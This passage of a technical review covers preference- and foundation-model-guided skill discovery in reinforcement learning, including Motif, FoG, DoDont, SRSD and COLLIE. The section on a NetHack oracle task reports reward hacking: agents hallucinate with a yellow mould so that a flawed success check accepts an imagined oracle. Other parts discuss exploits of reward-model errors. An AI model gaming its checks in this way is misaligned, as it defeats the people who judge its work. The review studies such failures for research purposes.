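Averaged over ten runs, agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both rewards scored highest. The agents' play helps explain this. The score rewards going deeper, so agents trained on it rushed down to levels whose monsters they could not handle. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. With both rewards, agents used those fighting skills to go deeper, though they died sooner. Motif's reward also arrives early, because Llama 2 favoured messages such as "The door opens.", so the agent did not have to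 discover that doors lead somewhere useful.

A control that gave every message the same value performed worse than Motif, so the gain came from the language model's choices and not just from seeking varied messages. Motif also made progress on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, even without the task's own reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents with random network distillation, a widely used novelty reward.

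Motif's agents behaved more as people would want in one respect. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward alone, though the latter figure varied widely between runs.

A sentence in Llama 2's prompt can change the agent's behaviour. Telling the model to prefer combat raised the agent's kills by 150% compared with a prompt that gave no hints about the game. However, the resulting reward also favoured attacking the pet, which the instruction had not exempted.

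Motif finishes all its comparisons before the new agent starts training. Christiano and colleagues found that this worked badly when the clips came from an unskilled agent. Motif's messages came from agents with up to a billion steps of training, and many messages recur throughout the game, so the new agent was less likely to encounter events missing from the reward model's training data. When Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair that included a screen from an episode scoring over 700, performance fell only slightly. It collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, which also left only a few tens of thousands of pairs.

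### A trick that neither reward taught alone

In one NetHack task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the sum of Motif's reward and this task reward succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

But the agents almost never left the first level. They stayed alive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mould, killed it and ate its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agents then stopped fighting and tried to survive near monsters until one looked like the oracle. The program that checks for success marked the task complete because an apparent oracle was next to the agent.

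Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce unwanted behaviour together. With the task reward alone, the agent never learned the trick. With Motif's reward alone, it learned to survive and fight but had no reason to look for an oracle, real or imagined. The combined reward gave it both the ability and the incentive, and the incentive was strong because the task reward had 100 times the weight of Motif's.

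The task reward itself was flawed, though, because its check accepted a hallucinated oracle. Agents trained on that reward alone were too weak to exploit the mistake. When the researchers changed the check to require a sober agent, Motif still solved the task, but less often. The trick also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a differently worded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

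Adding a preference reward to an exploration reward carries a similar risk. Exploration makes an agent better at reaching unusual states, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about states that no labeller has compared. Testing each reward separately would not reveal this problem. A person who was still labelling could see the agent exploiting the reward model's errors and mark that behaviour down, but Motif's reward model receives no new comparisons once the agent starts training.

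### Multiplying the exploration reward by a score

Yang and colleagues do without comparisons. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward for moving along z by a guidance score, f, which measures how desirable the new state is:

r = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The score is 1 for a desirable state and a lower number, c, for an undesirable one. The main experiments use c = 0, so the agent gets no reward for a step that ends in an undesirable state.

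When the agent's input is a list of measurements, the researchers describe it to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short program that computes the score. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the robot's front has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the input is a camera image, FoG uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns the image and two descriptions, such as "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over", into lists of numbers. The score is 1 if the image's list is more similar to the desirable description's list, and c otherwise.

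The researchers also tried a smooth score, exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are the image's similarities to the desirable and undesirable descriptions. It worked poorly, probably because running and flipping would earn almost the same reward when a and b are close. For example, similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 give a score of 0.507, and swapping them gives 0.493.

*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had already used this kind of multiplication in its DoDont method. DoDont trains a classifier on a few videos, usually four of desirable and four of undesirable behaviour. It then multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's estimate of how likely a step is to come from a desirable video.

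Both papers present multiplication as equivalent to changing METRA's distance limit. METRA requires ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for neighbouring states, and FoG's version is

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ f(s′)

If f(s′) is 0, φ must map both states to the same point, so the step earns nothing however far the robot moves. Yang and colleagues convert one form to the other by defining a rescaled function, φ̃(s) = f(s)·φ(s), which changes by f(s′)φ(s′) − f(s)φ(s) over one step. This equals f(s′)·(φ(s′) − φ(s)) in general only if f(s) = f(s′), so the two forms are not equivalent when the robot enters or leaves an undesirable state.

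The difference could matter at the edge of a hazard. Suppose z points east and a robot has just crossed a hazard from west to east. If it steps back into the hazard, it moves against z, but the multiplication turns the loss of 1 into 0. Stepping out again earns 1. Repeating the two steps earns 0.5 per step on average, so a robot that can go no further east would gain by repeatedly returning to the hazard. Under METRA's own reward or the changed limit, going back and forth earns nothing overall. Neither paper reports such behaviour.

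Kim and colleagues chose multiplication because it works from the start of training, whereas the changed limit has no effect on the agent until φ has learned to satisfy it. In their test on a four-legged robot, the version with the changed limit got worse at first and took a long time to recover.

### Withholding a reward compared with imposing a penalty

In the ten-step example for HaSD, going straight across the hazard earned an exploration reward of 10 and the detour earned 7. FoG multiplies the reward for the two hazardous steps by 0, which reduces the reward for going straight to 8. This is still more than the detour earns, so the agent crosses the hazard even though the score identifies the hazard perfectly.

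FoG can only withhold the reward the agent would have earned inside the hazard. That is 2 here, less than the 3 the agent loses by taking the detour, so going straight is still better. If crossing took four hazardous steps, going straight would earn 6, which is less than the detour would earn. HaSD's sum does not limit the penalty in this way, so a large enough α makes the detour better even when the hazard is narrow.

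Multiplication should work better against a bad posture, because a posture can last the whole episode. A cheetah that spends nine of its ten steps upside down keeps only a tenth of its reward, while one that runs upright keeps all of it.

Multiplying the exploration reward by the score also avoids two problems with adding them. The score lies between 0 and 1, so nobody has to match its scale to that of the exploration reward. And an agent that stands still in a desirable state earns nothing, because the score is multiplied by zero movement. If the two were added, the agent could collect the preference reward at every step without moving.

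Kim and colleagues compared multiplying METRA's reward by the classifier's output with adding the output at various weights. They used a cheetah robot with camera input and made the left half of its track hazardous. Multiplication did better than every sum, although they concede that careful tuning might close the gap. The test also suited multiplication, which withholds all reward in the hazardous half, because the robot never had to cross that half to reach safe ground. An isolated hazard with safe ground behind it would be a harder test.

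Fixed constraints, such as those in URSA and safety-aware skill discovery, avoid the choice between adding and multiplying. In the ten-step example, a limit of zero hazardous steps would rule out going straight, however much reward it earned. Yang and colleagues note, however, that safety-aware skill discovery works only with state measurements, not images.

### How often the cheetah flipped

Yang and colleagues ran each method three times. With state measurements as input, the cheetah trained with FoG learned not to roll, unlike the one trained with METRA. The table shows the results with camera images as input for the four methods that covered similar amounts of ground.

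| Method | Source of guidance | Episodes with flips |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | None | Over 70% |
| DoDont+ | Eight videos, with frames relabelled by CLIP | 50% |
| DoDont | Eight videos | Over 35% |
| FoG | Two descriptions, compared with images by CLIP | Fewest |

Some other methods also flipped rarely, but only because they hardly moved. These included LSD and an agent trained on FoG's score alone, without METRA's reward. That agent's failure to move suggests that the score is too noisy to teach movement and works only as a filter on a reward that already teaches it.

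The researchers also tested METRA+, which multiplies METRA's reward by a hand-written score, here a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping. The paper's text says that the robot hardly moved and rarely flipped under METRA+, but a caption contradicts this by listing METRA+ among the methods that made the robot travel widely and flip often. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, a similar score also did badly on the cheetah. They suggest that running sometimes triggered the flipping penalty, which discouraged the robot from learning to run.

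### Why the video classifier failed

DoDont's classifier was more than 97% accurate when its training stopped, yet it gave high scores to flips that were not in its videos. The explanation is the coloured floor, which METRA needs when it learns from images because they otherwise wouldn't show where the robot is. The classifier could separate desirable videos from undesirable ones by floor colour and ignore the robot's posture. If the running videos happened to show mostly orange floor and the flipping videos mostly blue, the classifier would give a high score to a flip on orange floor.

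Kim and colleagues had warned about this shortcut and designed their experiments to avoid it. When posture mattered, they gave the classifier images with a plain floor and the agent state measurements instead of images. In that set-up, DoDont learned to run without rolling or flipping. Yang and colleagues gave both the classifier and the agent the coloured images, so DoDont had the same input as FoG. They also took the eight videos from agents they had trained with FoG. The result therefore shows that DoDont can fail when cameras are the only source of information, but it does not show that DoDont fails under the conditions its designers recommend.

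CLIP is probably less prone to this mistake because FoG does not train it on the eight videos. CLIP learned to match images with captions from a much larger collection, in which no single background colour could stand for "flips over".

### When a hand-written score is better

Yang and colleagues also declared the right side of the cheetah's track and the bottom-left area of a four-legged robot's ground hazardous. CLIP cannot detect a boundary that isn't visible in the image, so they described the floor's colours instead, for example "The underneath plane is Yellow-Orange". Unlike METRA, FoG steered both robots mostly towards the safe areas.

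METRA+ did best on both robots. Its score for this task was 1 in the safe area and 0 in the hazardous one, a rule that fits in one line of code and is always correct. The same kind of score also did best in Kim and colleagues' hazard test. When the robot's position is available and the boundary is known, a foundation model only adds errors. DoDont succeeded on the four-legged robot but failed on the cheetah, where its classifier gave ambiguous scores to the starting positions. The researchers suspect that this discouraged exploration early in training.

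A foundation model is more useful for a behaviour that people can recognise but not easily put into a formula. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid using the descriptions "stretched" and "twisted", and marked "twisted" as desirable. Ten people then compared videos of randomly chosen skills from FoG and METRA, and picked FoG's as more twisted 90% of the time. In another test, a string held the humanoid upright and FoG was given a description of running. People picked FoG's movements as more like running 70% of the time. These comparisons show that FoG followed the descriptions, but METRA was an easy baseline to beat because it had no information about what the researchers wanted.

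Language can also define what counts as a different skill. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to describe each state in words, and limited how far apart φ could place two states by how much their descriptions differed in meaning. A robot earns reward only for changes that alter the description, so a prompt can confine its skills to one half of the ground or direct a robot arm towards an object. In one test, the arm's skills moved an object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the next best method's.

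*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar distance to evaluate finished skills rather than to guide training. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, describes videos of the skills, and a program measures how much the descriptions differ.

### Errors that stay in the score

FoG needs no human comparisons during training, only a description of what to encourage and what to avoid. This saves a lot of human effort, but nobody corrects the score if it is wrong. FoG also ran about 1.5 times slower than METRA because it calls CLIP.

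To test the effect of errors, Yang and colleagues reversed the cheetah's score at random during training. The more often they reversed it, the more the cheetah flipped. Coverage fell only from 29 to 26.7 when they reversed the score half of the time, which made it pure noise. METRA's reward evidently kept the robot moving whether or not the guidance made sense, so high coverage is weak evidence of good guidance.

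As with labellers' mistakes, consistent errors do more harm than random ones. If a model scores every flip on an orange floor too high, as DoDont's classifier might, the agent can learn to flip there and collect the full reward.

Even an accurate score can be too strict. With c = 0, FoG's four-legged robot flipped in less than 20% of cases but stayed near its starting point. With c = 0.1, it stopped flipping and covered much more ground, possibly because with c = 0 a robot on its back gets no reward until it happens to get up, so it has little to learn from. On the cheetah, much higher values, 0.5 and 0.8, led to more flips. Kim and colleagues likewise found that DoDont learned poorly when its score could not fall below 0.5. The best value of c therefore seems to depend on the robot, so multiplying still requires tuning.

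Combining several wishes makes this worse. Yang and colleagues wanted the cheetah to avoid flipping and to stay out of the right-hand area, and gave a score of 1 only to states that satisfied both. It learned not to flip but did not learn to stay out of the right-hand area. In other cases, agents followed neither wish or stopped moving.

Like HaSD's reward model, FoG's score is based on one moment at a time, so it doesn't reflect the order of events. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring sequences of states instead, which would be closer to the segments that human labellers compare.

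The FoG paper acknowledges that a foundation model's score may not be appropriate. When the model writes the score as a short program, a person can read it before training and see that "flipped" means tilted by more than 90 degrees. CLIP's score has no readable rule, so a person has to watch what the agent does to find a consistent error.

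## Labels in place of comparisons: SRSD and COLLIE

Motif and FoG saved human effort by taking judgements from a foundation model. Two methods published in 2026 keep a person as the judge but make the task easier by having them label one clip at a time instead of choosing between two. In SRSD (Hussonnois and colleagues, April 2026), the label names the kind of behaviour, such as running, or marks it irrelevant. In COLLIE (Luan and colleagues), the label is good, neutral or bad. SRSD avoids comparisons because it is meant for labellers who want several kinds of behaviour at once, while COLLIE avoids them because two clips may be too alike to compare.

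### One score for several kinds of behaviour

Suppose a labeller wants a simulated cheetah to learn both running and backflips. The labeller may call a tie when shown a clip of each. From enough ties, a reward model can learn that running and flipping are equally good and that both are better than standing still. But it outputs a single number, which doesn't show which of the two the cheetah is doing. If running is easier to learn, every skill can earn the full preference reward by running, and still earn the exploration reward by running at a different speed from the others.

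Answers that are not ties can be harder to interpret. If the labeller picks the run half the time and the backflip the other half, the model can't distinguish wanting both from choosing at random. Hussonnois and colleagues note, citing a mathematical result, that comparisons alone can't identify several kinds of preference. So when they use comparisons for several kinds of behaviour, they choose one kind first and make the comparison about that kind only.

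In SRSD, the labeller sees a single segment of 25 steps, marks it irrelevant if it shows none of the wanted behaviours, and otherwise picks the category that fits best. The researchers base this labelling method on work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people sort what they see into everyday categories without training.

### How often an answer is informative

The SRSD paper contains a proposition about how the two kinds of feedback scale. Let |C| be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let p be the probability that a random segment is irrelevant. If the wanted kinds are equally common, each accounts for a share

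q = (1 − p) / (|C| − 1)

of all segments. A label counts as informative if the segment shows any wanted kind, which has probability 1 − p. A comparison counts as informative if the first segment shows the kind chosen in advance and the second does not, which has probability q(1 − q). As the number of kinds grows, the probability for labels stays the same and the probability for comparisons falls roughly as 1/|C|.

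The derivation has a small error. A pair is just as informative if the segments come in the opposite order, so the probability for comparisons should be 2q(1 − q). This doubles the probability but doesn't change how it scales.

A more important assumption is that someone chooses the kind before the labeller sees the pair. If the chosen kind is "backflip" and the clips show a run and a jump, the answer provides no information about backflips. If the labeller could instead look at the pair first and then say "the left one is the better run", the pair would be uninformative only if both clips were irrelevant or both showed the same kind. The table gives the probabilities when half of all segments are irrelevant.

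| Probability that one answer is informative | 2 wanted kinds | 4 wanted kinds | 16 wanted kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Comparison, kind chosen in advance, as the paper counts it | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Comparison, kind chosen in advance, either order | 38% | 22% | 6% |
| Comparison, kind chosen by the labeller afterwards | 63% | 69% | 73% |

The disadvantage of comparisons therefore comes from fixing the kind in advance. Letting the labeller name the kind removes that disadvantage, whether they see one clip or two.

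The value of p can also matter a great deal, though the proposition treats it as a constant that doesn't. When the researchers drew segments at random, only 15% showed a wanted behaviour on the four-legged robot and only 2% on the one-legged hopper. At 2%, 1,400 labels would yield about 28 examples of wanted behaviour. Labelling also still depends on the number of kinds, because the relevant examples are divided among them. If half of 1,400 labels are relevant, each kind gets 350 examples when there are two kinds, but only about 44 when there are 16.

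### Matching skills to movements

SRSD's exploration reward comes from contrastive skill discovery, a family of methods that includes *CIC* (2022). Like EDL, these methods write the mutual information between states and skills as H(S) − H(S|Z), so they need one reward for visiting many states and another for making each skill's states predictable.

The second reward uses two neural networks. One turns a transition (a state and the state that follows it) into a list of numbers, and the other turns the skill z into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when that skill produced that transition, and dissimilar otherwise. The pseudocode for *CIC* computes the similarity of every skill to every transition in a batch and trains the networks to pick out the true matches.

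Suppose a batch has four transitions. The cosine similarity between a skill and its own transition is 0.8, and its similarity to each of the other three is 0.1. Dividing these by SRSD's temperature of 0.5 gives 1.6 and 0.2. The probability of picking the right transition is exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + 3·exp(0.2)) = 0.57, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. The diversity reward for the transition is the scaled similarity, 1.6.

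Unlike DIAYN's discriminator, the contrastive version only has to recognise a match, so it can handle skills described by many continuous numbers (64 in the navigation experiments and 32 for the simulated robots).

This reward alone doesn't make the agent explore, for the same reason that DIAYN's doesn't. SRSD therefore adds a novelty reward, the average log distance from a transition to its 16 nearest neighbours. PEBBLE uses a similar reward in pre-training.

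### Rewarding the right kind

SRSD's reward for a step is

r = r_exp + r_div + w·r_rel

where r_exp is the novelty reward, r_div is the diversity reward and r_rel is a relevance reward learned from the labels. The weight w is 0 until labelling starts. After that it equals the fraction of the feedback budget spent so far, so guidance becomes stronger as the program has more labels to base it on.

To learn r_rel, a neural network gives each step a score for every category. Adding up the scores over a segment and applying the softmax function gives the predicted probability of each label:

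P(c | segment) = exp(total score for c) / Σ exp(total score for each category)

This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that it splits probability among categories for one segment rather than between two segments. The relevance reward is the logarithm of the probability that the same formula gives the wanted category for a single step.

Unlike a preference reward, the relevance reward has a fixed zero. Adding a constant to every category's score doesn't change the reward, and a reward of 0 always means that the network gives the right category a probability of 1. The scale is still a problem. Suppose there are five categories and the right one scores 0.2 more than the others at every step. Over 25 steps the lead adds up to 5, and the network gives the right category a probability of 97%. But the reward for a single step is −1.45, compared with −1.65 if a different category had the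 lead. The agent gains only 0.2 per step by switching to the right category, while the diversity reward can range from −2 to 2.

The relevance reward also depends on which skill is active. The last few entries of z specify one of the wanted kinds of behaviour, and the reward counts only that kind. A skill assigned to backflips gets a low relevance reward for running, however well it runs. This part of SRSD, which the original HaSD lacks, prevents the skills from all learning the easiest behaviour.

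### Choosing what to label

Before each labelling session, the program draws a large number of segments and uses the current network to predict their labels. It discards those predicted to be irrelevant and takes an equal number from each relevant category, where there are enough. With four relevant categories and 140 labels per session, the quota is 35 per category.

With this rule, more than half of the labels went to wanted behaviours on every robot, and 79% did on the two-legged walker. The rule also spread labels more evenly across the kinds of wanted behaviour and improved the skills. But the network may misjudge a behaviour it has rarely seen. If the agent does its first backflip and the network mistakes it for a fall, the program discards the clip and the labeller never gets to correct the mistake.

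This risk increases once labelling ends, which happens early, judging by the paper's settings. For the simulated robots, labelling sessions take place every 20,000 steps, starting at step 20,000. At 140 labels per session, a budget of 1,400 runs out after ten sessions, at step 200,000 of 2,000,000. The relevance reward then stays fixed for the last 90% of training, much as the preference reward does in HaSD. Yet Hussonnois and colleagues note that some behaviours emerge only in the later stages of training.

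### SRSD's experiments

The first test took place in a round room, where HaSD struggled once the agent had to reach four or more sectors. After a million steps of training, the researchers sampled 1,000 skills and measured precision (how many of the skills were relevant) and recall (how much of the wanted sectors the skills covered). With 16 sectors, SRSD still covered all of them fairly evenly.

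The counting argument fits this result. Suppose half of the segments are irrelevant and HaSD divides 1,400 comparisons equally among the sectors. With two sectors, each gets about 260 informative comparisons, not far below the 350 informative labels from SRSD. With 16 sectors, each gets about 5 informative comparisons, compared with 44 informative labels from SRSD.

The test also favoured labels because the hidden reward was 1 inside the wanted sector and 0 outside, so two clips that both missed the sector scored the same, even if one came much closer. A person comparing them would probably have preferred the closer one, and HaSD could have learned from that. Some of SRSD's lead may also come from how it chooses clips, since the original HaSD draws pairs at random.

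The second test used a simulated cheetah, walker, hopper and four-legged robot, each with four tasks, such as running forwards or doing a backflip. (FoG's designers treated flips as unwanted, but here the labeller asked for them.) The researchers later tested the skills on the same tasks that the labeller had asked for. SRSD and HaSD each received 1,400 simulated human judgements, so they had information about the test that the unsupervised methods did not.

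The test followed a protocol from URLB, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. After 2 million steps of skill discovery, each method gets another 100,000 steps on a task, now with the task's own reward:

1. For the first 4,000 steps, the program tries out randomly drawn skills and keeps the one that earns the most.
2. For the remaining 96,000 steps, it trains that skill further on the task reward.

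After skill discovery, the protocol therefore selects skills by task reward instead of human judgment. For SRSD and HaSD, the program drew only from skills meant to be relevant. The researchers used five random seeds and evaluated each ten times, for 50 scores per task. They also recorded how a randomly drawn skill performed (zero-shot) and how the best skill performed before further training (few-shot).

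They summarised the results as a probability of improvement, the chance that SRSD beats another method on a randomly chosen task, where 0.5 means the methods are equally good. SRSD scored significantly above 0.5 against all the unsupervised methods in all three tests. HaSD came closer. With four wanted kinds, the skills HaSD learned from 1,400 comparisons were reliably worse than those SRSD learned from 1,400 labels only after the agent had trained on the task itself.

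Hussonnois and colleagues tested SRSD with budgets of 40, 100, 400 and 1,400 labels. Zero-shot performance fell as the budget shrank, but even with 40 labels SRSD did better than ComSD, a contrastive method that uses none. Forty labels across five categories is an average of eight per category. That may have been enough because each robot had only four wanted behaviours, which probably look quite different from one another.

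The simulated labeller was imperfect: the probability that it gave a segment a task's label was the segment's performance on that task as a fraction of a threshold. A segment that reached 75% of the threshold got the label three times out of four and was otherwise labelled "irrelevant". The researchers also tried reversing some labels. An error rate of 10% did some harm, and one above 50% severely degraded the zero-shot and few-shot results, though further training still improved the skills.

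The researchers then labelled segments themselves in the round room with four sectors. They gave 400 labels in twelve 90-second sessions, which took about 20 minutes with pauses. Training stopped for each session and resumed with the new labels, so the feedback came during training, unlike in the human test of HaSD. The resulting skills looked similar to those from simulated labels, though the paper gives no scores to compare them.

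The human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because the program rejected paths that ended just outside a sector, while people often accepted them. SRSD apparently worked despite the difference, but the method's designers did the labelling, and they were judging only the paths of a dot in a room.

### Spreading a few labels: COLLIE

SRSD's "irrelevant" label covers both a cheetah that stands still and one that damages itself. With COLLIE, the labeller can call the first neutral and the second bad. COLLIE also needs fewer labels, usually 40, because it doesn't train a network on them. Luan and colleagues argue that a network trained on so little data would overfit, so it would fit the labelled clips but be unreliable on others.

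Instead, COLLIE gives each new state a score according to the labelled states nearest to it. Each label covers a segment of 20 states, and every state in the segment gets the same label, so 40 labels produce 800 labelled states. The program measures distance in the space of φ, the function that METRA learns for its exploration reward. For a state s, let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good state. The guidance score is

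w(s) = (0·e^(−d₀) + 1·e^(−d₁) + 2·e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

Suppose the distances are 3 to the nearest bad state, 2 to the nearest neutral one and 1 to the nearest good one. The three exponentials are 0.050, 0.135 and 0.368, or 9%, 24% and 67% of their total. The score is 0.24 × 1 + 0.67 × 2 = 1.58. If all three distances were equal, the score would be 1. The program multiplies METRA's reward by this score, as FoG and DoDont do with theirs, so the agent can earn up to twice the usual reward in a good area and almost nothing in a bad one.

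The distances must reflect what people care about. An upright robot and a fallen one at the same spot may differ only in a few joint angles, so straight-line distance between raw measurements would place them close together. METRA's φ places two states no further apart than the number of steps between them. Luan and colleagues reason that consecutive states are usually about equally desirable, so a label should also apply to states close by in φ.

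METRA's limit doesn't guarantee that labels can be spread safely. It ensures that states close in time are close in φ, but spreading labels safely requires that states close in φ be equally desirable. A function that mapped every state to the same point would satisfy the limit but be useless for spreading labels. METRA's objective prevents this extreme case by pushing states apart along the directions in which the robot travels. But nothing requires φ to separate two postures that a robot can adopt at the same place, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

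### What the error bound promises

Luan and colleagues prove a bound on how often the labels spread in this way are wrong. If one assigns each state to the category with the highest share, the result is always the category of the nearest labelled state. Statisticians call this a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a bound on its error has been known since 1967. For three categories it is

error ≤ 2P* − 1.5(P*)²

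where P* is the lowest error any classifier could achieve. P* is above zero if people don't always give the same state the same label. If P* is 10%, the bound is 0.2 − 0.015 = 18.5%. The error can therefore be at most about twice the best possible.

The bound holds only in the limit of infinitely many labels in each category. With enough labels, the nearest labelled state is practically identical to the state in question, so its label is as reliable as a new label for that state. Forty clips are far from this limit. The proof also assumes that the labelled states are independent random samples, but COLLIE's come in runs of 20 consecutive states, from clips that the program chose because they were unusual. The simulated labeller in most of the experiments follows a fixed rule, so if φ kept all the relevant information, P* would be 0 and the bound would guarantee no errors in the limit, but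 it can't be used to predict how many errors to expect from 40 labels.

Labelling whole segments adds another kind of error, because the simulated labeller calls a segment bad if any of its states is bad. If the robot enters a hazard only on the last step, the labeller also marks the 19 safe states before it as bad. This effectively widens each hazard. The wider margin is a sensible precaution if the hazard could destroy the robot, but it also discourages the agent from using safe ground nearby.

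### When COLLIE asks

For each session, COLLIE draws 50 candidate segments and shows the labeller the five furthest from anything labelled so far. On three tasks with the four-legged Ant robot, this worked better than choosing segments at random or choosing those whose category was uncertain, a rule that had done well with comparisons in B-Pref. With so few labels, learning about new areas seems to matter more than locating the exact boundary between good and bad ones.

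COLLIE's labelling sessions continue for most of the training. On the Ant, they start after 2,000 of 10,000 epochs and recur every 1,000 epochs, so the eighth and last comes at epoch 9,000. The labeller can therefore respond to behaviour that appears late, unlike in HaSD and SRSD, where the listed schedules stop within the first 15% of training. COLLIE also saves the labeller's time, but the Ant has no guidance for the first fifth of its training and enters hazards freely. At eight episodes per epoch, it explores for 16,000 episodes before anyone labels a clip, compared with 400 or 750 in the HaSD experiments.

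The score can change abruptly after a session, so the researchers phase it in and report that this improves the skills. The published settings raise doubts about this result. With the recommended setting, the phase-in ends after 20% of training, which is when labelling starts. If both numbers are right, the score was at full strength from the first label onwards, as it would have been without the phase-in. The reported differences, such as 1,149 against 992 in one task, would then be due to chance. Differences of that size between COLLIE and other methods also call for caution, because each average comes from only five runs.

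### COLLIE's experiments

Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE on ten tasks. In most of them, the robot had to avoid an unsafe area, such as everything outside a wedge to the north, everything outside a circle, or four round holes. Their main measure, safe coverage, is the number of safe grid squares visited minus the number of unsafe ones visited. The table gives averages for six tasks. COLLIE used 40 labels for each of the first four and 100 for each of the last two, in which the robot's input was camera images. In the last column, COLLIE uses a perfect hand-written score instead of labels.

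| Task | METRA | DoDont, online version | COLLIE | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, north only | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, inside a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Cheetah, right side only | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |
| Four-legged robot, north only (camera) | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid, four holes (camera) | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

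COLLIE came close to the perfect score on most tasks, but its lead over DoDont was clear only inside the circle. DoDont was also not designed for these conditions. It normally learns from a few well-chosen videos, but here it learned from random recordings of the agent, collected during training.

On the task with four holes, METRA, which had no guidance, scored higher than COLLIE because it covered so much safe ground that its visits to the holes had little effect on its score. About 75% of the squares METRA visited were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. These percentages and the scores in the table imply that METRA's skills entered roughly 600 unsafe squares and COLLIE's about 130. Anyone worried about damage would prefer COLLIE, despite its lower score.

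On a task in which the cheetah must not flip, COLLIE scored 216, compared with 187 for METRA. This is some evidence that φ can separate postures, at least on that robot. When Luan and colleagues limited φ by the straight-line distance between raw states instead, the score fell to 104. They take this as proof that the learned space matters for spreading labels. But the change also affects how the robot explores, because it makes METRA's exploration reward similar to LSD's, and LSD alone scored 71.

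With fewer labels, results became worse and less reliable. On the north-only task, the average score was 1,036 with 20 labels and 801 with 10, and scores varied widely between runs. Both averages were still much higher than the −1,426 scored by unguided METRA, which used no labels. On the task with four holes, however, scores with 10 or 20 labels were lower than METRA's.

People labelled clips for one task, the circle. They saw drawings of the robot's path and gave 40 labels in each of five runs. The average score was 361, compared with 362 for simulated labels. The labellers had instructions describing the safe area, so the result shows that people can apply a known rule accurately, but it doesn't test how COLLIE handles preferences that people have not put into words.

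Guidance also left some safe ground unexplored. With four holes, no skill reached the area directly behind a hole, even with the perfect score. Luan and colleagues attribute this to the reward for moving along z. An agent whose z points at a hole has to go around it. Once past, it earns the most reward by continuing parallel to z rather than turning in behind the hole. Giving the skills more dimensions didn't help. The researchers suggest adding a reward for novelty, such as the one in SRSD.

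### What labels gain and lose

Luan and colleagues reject comparisons because labellers often can't tell two segments apart, a problem they expect to be worse in skill discovery, where there are many possible tasks and little feedback. The argument is plausible for early training, when most clips show similar twitching. But they did not compare COLLIE with HaSD, CDP or any other method that uses comparisons, so their results don't show how much this problem affects such methods. SRSD's tests against HaSD are the only direct evidence in the two papers, but they concern several kinds of behaviour, not clips that look alike.

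Labels took about as long to give as comparisons. The 400 labels for SRSD took 18 minutes, or 2.7 seconds each. For HaSD, members of the same team made comparisons at 2.6 seconds each, also from still images of paths. Labels can therefore save time only if fewer answers are needed. At SRSD's rate, COLLIE's 40 labels would take less than two minutes, though the labeller would have to come back for eight sessions.

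A label also discards differences within a category. A smooth run and a clumsy one are both "running", so SRSD gives the agent little incentive to improve a run once the network recognises it. A comparison would show which run the labeller prefers. Early in training, a labeller may have to call every clip irrelevant, although some are closer to the wanted behaviour than others. Comparisons could identify these clips and guide the agent towards that behaviour.

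On the other hand, a "bad" label provides a fixed reference point for setting a limit on harmful behaviour, which comparisons do not. COLLIE uses the label only to reduce the exploration reward, so, like FoG, it may not keep an agent out of a narrow hazard. But the same labels could be used to train a predictor of unacceptable states for a method that enforces limits.

### Comparisons from people who want different things

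Comparisons can still be used when there are several kinds of wanted behaviour, if a program can work out which answers belong together. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies labellers who have different goals but agree on what is dangerous. In one environment, each labeller wants a simulated ball to reach a different corner of a map, and all of them want it to avoid six hazards. Lin and Brown aim to reuse these comparisons for a new task, such as reaching a different point, when the reward for that task doesn't account for the hazards.

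They write each labeller's reward as a sum:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

Here z stands for the labeller's personal goal, which the program never observes. The shared part is −K in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. One approach is to train a single reward model on all the labellers' comparisons and add it to the new task's reward, much as HaSD adds a preference reward to an exploration reward. Lin and Brown prove that with unlimited data such a model ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if K is larger than anything a labeller could gain by breaking the rule.

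However, the model also learns the labellers' goals. If most of the comparisons come from people who want to reach the north-east corner, the model rewards going there, whatever the new task is. The researchers prove that if one goal accounts for a large enough share of the data, the model's ranking matches that of the people with that goal. The relative weight of the two rewards also has to be tuned.

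Their method combines skills instead of rewards:

1. **Group the answers.** The program receives comparisons in sets of 16, each from one labeller. A neural network reads a set and summarises the labeller's goal in four numbers.
2. **Learn the skills.** A reward model that receives those four numbers learns to predict the answers. A policy, which also receives them, then learns to act as that labeller would like. A second version of the method trains the policy directly on the comparisons.
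3. **Combine the skills.** For the new task, another policy chooses the four numbers at each step. It trains on the new task's reward alone, while the skills stay fixed.

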